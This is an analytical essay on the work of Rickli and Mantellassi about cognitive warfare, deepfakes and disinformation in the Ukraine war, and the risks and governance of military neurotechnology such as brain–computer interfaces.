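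In *Cognitive warfare*, Deppe and Schaal (2024) found similar problems in NATO's version of the concept, which overlaps with hybrid warfare, the mixing of military and non-military means. They propose that an operation should count as cognitive warfare only if it seeks to alter people's thinking, forms part of a hostile contest for power and uses technology to increase its effect. The GCSP definition does not require the use of technology. Deppe and Schaal also leave open whether the mind is a "sixth domain" of war, alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, while Rickli, Mantellassi and Glasser write as if it were already becoming one.

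In *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare*, Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor (2026) defend the concept of cognitive warfare. They accept that a definition based only on effects becomes too vague, so they define it by its target: the shared standards of truth, values, identities, trust and expectations that hold a society together. This makes it clearer what an attacker is trying to damage. But politicians, preachers and campaigners also try to change people's values and whom they trust, so the definition still needs a way to separate an attack from ordinary persuasion.

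### Rules against subversion

Rickli, Mantellassi and Glasser propose "subversion control", modelled on arms control. The laws of war rely on concepts of force, territory and visible damage, so they barely cover manipulation that causes no physical injury. The researchers want states to agree on rules of responsible behaviour and ban some methods. They also call for regulation of AI and neurotechnology, public education that starts in school, closer monitoring of new technology, and research on what "attack", "weapon" and "injury" should mean when the target is the mind.

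Rickli, Mantellassi and Glasser fear that without such rules, states will race to develop these tools and be tempted to use them first, because a victim may not realise that an attack is under way. This secrecy would also make the rules hard to enforce, since a government can deny any link to a network of fake accounts. They list this deniability among the attractions of cognitive warfare. A vague ban could also allow a government to call foreign journalism or domestic dissent a cognitive attack, which is close to the danger of censorship that Mantellassi raised in 2020.

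Education is the most practical of their proposals, because a country can prepare its citizens without first proving who is attacking them. Dorigoni recommends something similar, which she calls "cognitive security". She would protect how people and institutions make decisions before anyone exploits their weaknesses, and would stop using the language of war.

### The information war in Ukraine

In their 2024 paper, Rickli and Mantellassi discuss deepfakes in the war in Ukraine as an example of AI in its disruptive role. The best known showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. It appeared on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the invasion, though Rickli and Mantellassi date it to March 2023. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), hackers also put false surrender messages on the news ticker of a Ukrainian television channel that day. Zelensky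 quickly recorded a denial, and Ukrainians mocked the video's poor quality.

Rickli and Mantellassi accept that the fake was crude and that deepfakes had little effect on the battlefield, but they see the fake as a sign of how quickly a new technology can enter a war. John Scott-Railton, a disinformation researcher quoted in Fortune (2022), warned against assuming that later fakes would be as crude. The episode also shows the value of a fast reply from somebody the audience trusts, which a less prominent victim, or one without an internet connection, might not have managed.

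They write that Ukraine "retaliated" with a highly realistic deepfake of Vladimir Putin in June 2023. Hackers broadcast a fake Putin speech on Russian television and radio on 5 June. In it, the fake Putin announced a Ukrainian invasion, martial law and general mobilisation, and told people in the border regions to evacuate. But Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Faked Putin TV Speech of Attack on Russia, Kremlin Says* (2023) reported no indication of who was responsible, and the International Press Institute recorded the source as unknown. Ukraine had an obvious motive, but that does not prove it made the broadcast.

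Much of the influence campaign they describe did not require deepfakes. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, identified at least 193 websites spreading pro-Russian content. They had covered local news in Russia and Ukraine until the invasion, then turned to occupied Ukrainian territory and later to Western countries that supported Kyiv. The sites published only material copied in bulk from elsewhere. Their number shows how easily a campaign can expand, but not how many people read or believed them. Within weeks of the French report exposing it, the network had grown significantly in the European Union, according to EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024).

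Rickli and Mantellassi expected generative AI to make fakes indistinguishable from real recordings. More recent work also suggests that AI is expanding what propagandists and governments can do. *Targeted Threats, Persistent Practices*, a conference paper on digital repression, finds that AI strengthens at least four of six common techniques: surveillance, censorship, social manipulation and cyberattacks. But evidence of what the tools can do is easier to find than evidence of their effects. *Cognitive Warfare in Historical Perspective*, for instance, describes AI-made content as a real change but does not assess whether particular operations succeeded.

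Russia's methods at home and in occupied territory were closer to the digital authoritarianism described in Mantellassi's earlier paper. The Kremlin made criticism of the war a crime, reportedly spent $1.9 billion on domestic propaganda in 2022 and rerouted internet traffic in occupied areas through Russia. This control does not depend on persuading everyone, because it also limits what people can read and makes dissent dangerous.

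Rickli and Mantellassi argue that many commentators took too narrow and "Western-centric" a view when they declared Ukraine the winner of the information war early in the conflict. They agree that Zelensky's skill on social media, and a state-backed group of about 1,300 marketers, designers and engineers, helped to win Western support. That support mattered on the battlefield because it brought weapons and sanctions. But they argue that Russia was very effective elsewhere. In countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, it drew on existing resentment of the West and blamed Western actions for rising food and gas prices.

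They are right that Western opinion is a poor measure of world opinion, but their evidence for Russia's success is thin. They cite UN votes to show that about half the world's governments sided with Russia or did not condemn it, but 141 of the 193 member states voted to condemn the invasion in March 2022. Only the vote a month later to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council, with 93 in favour, fits their description. Governments also vote with trade, arms supplies and old alliances in mind, so an abstention does not show that Russian messages persuaded anyone. If resentment of the West was already strong, Russia may have gained sympathy without changing many minds.

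## What risks does he see in military neurotechnology, and how could it be governed?

Mantellassi expects military interest in neurotechnology to grow faster than the rules governing the technology. He often raises the concern that linking a soldier's brain to an AI system could make it hard to tell who or what decided to use force. He accepts that most military neurotechnology is still at the research stage, and he wants governments to prepare while it is.

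He introduced the subject in April 2022 in a short note for GCSP. Scientists had crudely controlled the behaviour of mice, and he wrote that similar methods would soon work on people, a prospect he called "brain hacking". A week later, in another GCSP note on synthetic biology, he was more careful not to exaggerate. He warned that cheap DNA and simpler techniques were giving more people the means to make dangerous pathogens. But he called the current threat relatively low and said fears that anyone could soon make a deadly virus in a garage were overblown.

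In *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer for the disarmament community, Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) reject the term "brain hacking" because people use it for cyberattacks, manipulation and even self-improvement. They point out that someone who breaks into a brain-reading headset has hacked the headset, not the brain.

### How the technology works

Neurotechnology includes sensing devices, which record the activity of the brain or nerves; stimulation devices, which change that activity with electricity, magnetic fields, light or ultrasound; and interfaces, which connect the nervous system to a machine. An electroencephalogram (EEG), for example, senses electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. The best-known interfaces are brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn brain activity into signals a device can use. A one-way BCI either reads from the brain or sends signals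 to it, and a two-way BCI does both.

Devices also differ in how far they enter the body. Surgeons place invasive devices inside the skull, as in deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. They can insert partially invasive ones through a blood vessel, without open brain surgery. Users wear non-invasive ones, such as headbands. Implants give a clearer signal, but they can move inside the body and need years of maintenance. According to Grand-Clément and colleagues, some users of the "Second Sight" visual implant lost vision when its maker went bankrupt. An army that gave its soldiers implants would have to plan for the soldiers' care long after they left the service.

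Mantellassi and Madziwa describe three kinds of present limits: the components are immature, the body degrades devices and signals, and scientists still do not fully understand the brain. Grand-Clément and colleagues write that the wearable BCIs people use to give commands remain slow, noisy and inaccurate. BCIs cannot decode complex thoughts.

### From a brain signal to a robot's movement

An Australian Army trial shows how a BCI can control a machine. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Brain waves control robot dog's moves* (2022), soldiers direct a four-legged robot while wearing a HoloLens, a headset that adds images to the wearer's view. The process has five steps:

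1. The headset displays six white squares that flicker at different rates. Each square stands for a preset destination, according to The Defense Post.
2. The soldier concentrates on one square, and the visual cortex at the back of the brain responds in time with its flicker.
3. A sensor on the back of the head detects this response, and a circuit amplifies it.
4. An AI decoder works out which square matches the signal. Defense One (2023) reports that this ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer.
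5. The computer sends the robot the matching destination, and the robot walks there.

The system detects which of six squares has the soldier's attention. It does not read a plan or an intention, and the robot controls its own walking. Francesca Iacopi, one of the researchers, gave its accuracy as 94% in ASME's *AI Helps Soldiers Bark Orders Telepathically to Robot Dogs*, far above the roughly 17% expected from random guessing. But about one command in seventeen would still be wrong, which matters much more if the robot is armed.

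This was a test at a training area, not operational use. Gielas (2025), in *Warfare at the speed of thought*, writes that BCIs are "no longer speculative" because countries such as the United States and China are testing them in the field. Mantellassi and Madziwa say military use is in its very early stages and much of the research takes place in laboratories. Both accounts can be true, because an army can test a device in the field for years without adopting it.

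Companies' claims need more caution. In September 2026, the British start-up NeuroDoctrine had an operator fly three small drones using a headband. The company advertises 98% accuracy and more than 500 machines per operator, but it has published no test data for either figure, according to Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026). The headband takes about six hours to calibrate for each new user.

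### What armies might use it for

Sensors and AI give soldiers more information and less time to act on it. Some experts therefore see humans as the slowest part of the system, and neurotechnology as a way to help them keep up. Armies also have a medical reason to pursue neurotechnology, because many of their members suffer injuries that it may help treat.

| Area | Possible uses | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
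| Battlefield | Steering robots and drones | Tested with small numbers |
| Battlefield | Detecting fatigue or lost concentration | Under study |
| Battlefield | Commanders altering soldiers' emotions or behaviour through implants | Speculative |
| Training and screening | Faster learning; brain scans to select recruits and assign roles | Mostly research |
| Healthcare | Control of artificial limbs; treatment of post-traumatic stress disorder | Most advanced, through civilian medicine |
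| Intelligence and interrogation | Faster analysis of surveillance data; lie detection; altering memories | Research or speculation |

Mantellassi and Madziwa consider controlling uncrewed vehicles one of the most probable uses of BCIs, and they repeat a forecast that BCIs will soon allow soldiers to operate swarms. Speakers at UNIDIR's Innovations Dialogue in November 2025 were more cautious and expected the first realistic uses in medical rehabilitation, recruitment and training, where conditions are easier to control. If BCIs reach combat, special forces will probably adopt them first.

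The Australian trial supports the cautious view. Choosing among six destinations on a training ground is much easier than directing a swarm under fire. A BCI must also outperform a joystick, a voice command or a button, and the primer does not make that comparison. Meta's choices suggest that reading the brain may not be the easiest way to get hands-free control. The company gave up its BCI research in 2021 because a product was too far off, then in 2025 launched smart glasses with a wristband that reads muscle signals. Mantellassi and Madziwa list the military value of these technologies as a question for further research.

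### Human control over weapons

The primer covers eight categories of risk, but Mantellassi and Madziwa state that an in-depth assessment is beyond its scope. They do not estimate how likely or serious each danger is. Some of the dangers are familiar from other connected devices. Hackers could steal brain data or feed false signals to a BCI, and criminals or terrorists could misuse commercial products. Data from consumer headsets could also make influence campaigns more personal, which extends Mantellassi's earlier concern about cognitive warfare.

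Human control is a harder problem. Governments already disagree about how much control a person must have over an autonomous weapon. Mantellassi and Madziwa argue that a brain-computer interface could blur the boundary between the machine's input and the person's judgement. Faster communication between the two could also leave the person less time to think and give the algorithm more influence.

Grand-Clément and colleagues note that a BCI could also strengthen control by letting an operator take in more information and give orders sooner. But this requires a very reliable device, and the decoder must separate a decision from a passing thought. A soldier may imagine firing and decide against it, and a trigger separates the two because the soldier has to move a finger to fire. An emergency stop is also harder to design when the device is inside someone's head, because a sudden shutdown could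 injure the user.

The severity of the problem depends on the device. In the Australian trial, the soldier made a clear choice among fixed options, so the main danger was a misread signal. A two-way BCI that feeds advice from an AI system into the brain would be far more troubling, because the user might not notice its influence. The primer would be more useful to diplomats if it sorted concerns about control by type of device.

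### Who is responsible?

If a soldier receives a machine's input subconsciously, they may be unable to tell it from their own thoughts. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that this would make it difficult to assign responsibility for an unlawful attack. Criminal courts usually need to establish what the accused intended, which the soldier might not know.

The Innovations Dialogue extended the problem to commanders, who can be liable for crimes they should have foreseen. If they receive live data on a soldier's stress and exhaustion, they will find it harder to claim they had no warning. If they can also change the soldier's mental state remotely, they may share responsibility for what the soldier does.

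Implants could also complicate the treatment of captured soldiers. The law protects fighters who surrender, provided they stop fighting, but a captor may be unable to tell whether a prisoner has an implant or can still use it to call in a strike. Armies might then treat every soldier with an implant as a permanent threat. Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest an off switch that the user controls and a trusted third party to verify that the device is off. No army is known to use such implants, so this is a problem to solve at the design stage.

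Legal scholars disagree about whether existing law is adequate for military neurotechnology. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful, and Grand-Clément and colleagues argue that this duty covers BCIs used in attacks. In *Weaponising neurotechnology*, Noll (2014) argued that such a check is impossible because the law of war rests on the assumption that thinking takes place in one human being and in language, whereas these weapons spread it across people and machines. That objection is much stronger against a two-way system that shapes its user's decisions than against a device that merely replaces a joystick, which lawyers can review like any other control system. In *Neurotechnology & the law*, Lloyd and Lambert (2026) still find "profound gaps" in the law on responsibility and human agency.

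### Mental privacy

Brain data can reveal something about a person's attention, fatigue or emotions, and soldiers have less freedom than civilians to withhold it. Mantellassi and Madziwa ask what would happen to soldiers' bodies and minds after they stopped using a device, and whether they could refuse one in the first place. Consent is doubtful when a superior makes the request. Speakers at the Innovations Dialogue added that recruits from poor backgrounds may feel pressure to accept an enhancement for money or other benefits.

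This risk is more immediate than many of the others because monitoring needs only a wearable sensor. Sternstein (2026) reported in *AI-powered military neurotech* that the US Air Force and the start-up Neurable have a $1.2 million project to study whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness. Some scientists told Sternstein that AI may become able to monitor mental states before anyone can properly protect the data.

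Inaccurate data could do as much harm as a leak. Grand-Clément and colleagues warn that people tend to treat brain data as the truth about a person. A commander might therefore deny someone a post because of a faulty reading. The primer is itself too confident about brain scans. It presents them as able to identify fast learners and people who tolerate stress or lack of sleep, but that does not show that a scan selects soldiers better than an ordinary test.

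### AI and the prospect of an arms race

AI makes modern BCIs possible because it finds patterns in noisy brain signals. Mantellassi calls this convergence, and he has argued since 2022 that it makes both technologies harder to predict and regulate. It also gives neurotechnology AI's faults. In *Neurotechnologies* (2023), Chavarriaga, Rickli and Mantellassi pointed out that most brain research takes place in rich countries and that scientists poorly understand differences between the sexes. A decoder trained on data from this research may work less well for some soldiers than for others.

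Mantellassi and Madziwa conclude that military neurotechnology can be responsible only if military AI is. Their conclusion is convincing for devices that rely on AI to interpret signals, but it doesn't cover the surgical risks of an implant or a soldier's right to refuse one, which would remain even if the AI were perfect.

They also fear an "enhancement race", in which states skip safeguards because they expect their rivals to do so. Their evidence is mostly expert opinion, and they do not show that such a race has begun. But states can compete over a technology before they know whether it works. People who know the risks well can still favour faster adoption. The military scholar Łukasz Kamieński, who commented on drafts of the primer and spoke at the Innovations Dialogue, has argued that democracies must start applying research on brain stimulation, according to CERL's *“Neurotech” research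 capable of creating an edge on the battlefield*.

### From general principles to arms control

Mantellassi's proposals became more specific between 2023 and 2025. Chavarriaga and colleagues considered neurotechnology as a whole, including medical and consumer products, and treated military rivalry mainly as an obstacle to agreement. The UNIDIR primer discusses which parts of the arms control system could deal with military uses.

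| | April 2023 (GCSP) | November 2025 (UNIDIR) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main concerns | Privacy, ethics and human rights | International security and disarmament |
| Proposals | Monitor the technology; combine laws, treaties, standards and ethical guidance; include all regions and social groups; coordinate with rules on AI, data and bioweapons; inform the public | Consider export controls; bring neurotechnology into talks on cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and military AI; check the biological and chemical weapons treaties; consider new rules later |

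Much of the 2023 paper is about "neurorights", proposed human rights that would protect the mind. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect mental privacy and free will. Critics replied that existing rights already cover privacy and freedom, that free will has no agreed definition, and that a strict right to mental integrity could prevent brain surgery. Chavarriaga and colleagues were open to binding law but wanted it to be flexible enough to change with the technology. They also doubted that companies would regulate themselves, because businesses had largely ignored voluntary ethical guidance.

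The primer's proposals do not mention neurorights by name, but they include export controls and the talks on autonomous weapons, which the earlier paper's did not. These differences may be due more to his new audience of diplomats and a different co-author than to a change of mind. He argues in both papers that governments should not regulate neurotechnology separately from AI.

Mantellassi and Madziwa order their options by urgency and put export controls first, because commercial devices are spreading before military ones. They acknowledge that governments would have to decide what to control without denying patients useful treatments. The Australian robot shows how difficult that would be, since it used a commercial headset and a hobbyist's computer, and only the sensor was unusual. Speakers at the Innovations Dialogue suggested narrower targets: BCIs, high-resolution neural sensors and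 AI models trained on brain data. Controls on sensors would be the most practical of these, since officials can inspect a physical part more easily than they can trace a copied model.

Adding brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) to the UN talks on autonomous weapons would let diplomats who already debate human control consider how BCIs affect it. It would also add another difficult subject to a slow negotiation. A modest first step would be to ask whether each proposed definition of human control still makes sense when the operator uses a BCI.

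The conventions on biological and chemical weapons would cover a drug or toxin that attacks the brain. Mantellassi and Madziwa suggest that the treaties are broad enough to cover other neurotechnologies with no peaceful justification. That reading is too generous, because the biological convention's peaceful-purposes test applies to biological agents and toxins, and a device that disrupts the brain with a magnetic field is neither. They accept that some devices may fall outside both treaties but consider a new process premature. By contrast, a 2020 article by Filippa Lentzos and Isobel Butorac, cited in the primer, called for a treaty on weapons controlled by thought.

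### What the Innovations Dialogue added

The conference brought together 17 speakers and more than 600 participants, and its report summarises what the speakers said, so its recommendations are not simply Mantellassi's own. Grand-Clément and colleagues propose four steps for governments:

- Build scientific monitoring and expertise into disarmament work, which is also the purpose of UNIDIR's Watchtower project.
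- Draw on the UN Human Rights Council's work on neurotechnology when writing rules for military use.
- Use existing disarmament forums to examine which treaties already apply, and encourage states to report relevant military research voluntarily.
- Help smaller and poorer states take part from the beginning.

Voluntary reporting is the newest of these proposals compared with the primer. It could reduce the suspicion that drives an arms race, and it does not require states to agree on what a neuroweapon is. But states with the most advanced secret programmes have the least reason to report them. Reviewing existing treaties is easier to start and would test the primer's broad reading of them.

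The report also recommends that governments treat brain data as a strategic asset, with strict rules on storage and transfer abroad. These rules would protect soldiers from foreign intelligence services but not from their own commanders, who would still hold the data.

The primer cites a draft recommendation on neurotechnology ethics from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's member states adopted the final text in November 2025, the month the primer appeared, and it took effect on 12 November (Smedley, 2025). It is meant to guide national policy and emphasises human dignity, rights and freedoms, but it does not bind governments (UN News, 2025). Grand-Clément and colleagues, writing after its adoption, found that governance efforts had still not considered military applications. The Human Rights Council is also preparing guidelines on neurotechnology, which they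 suggest extending to military use.
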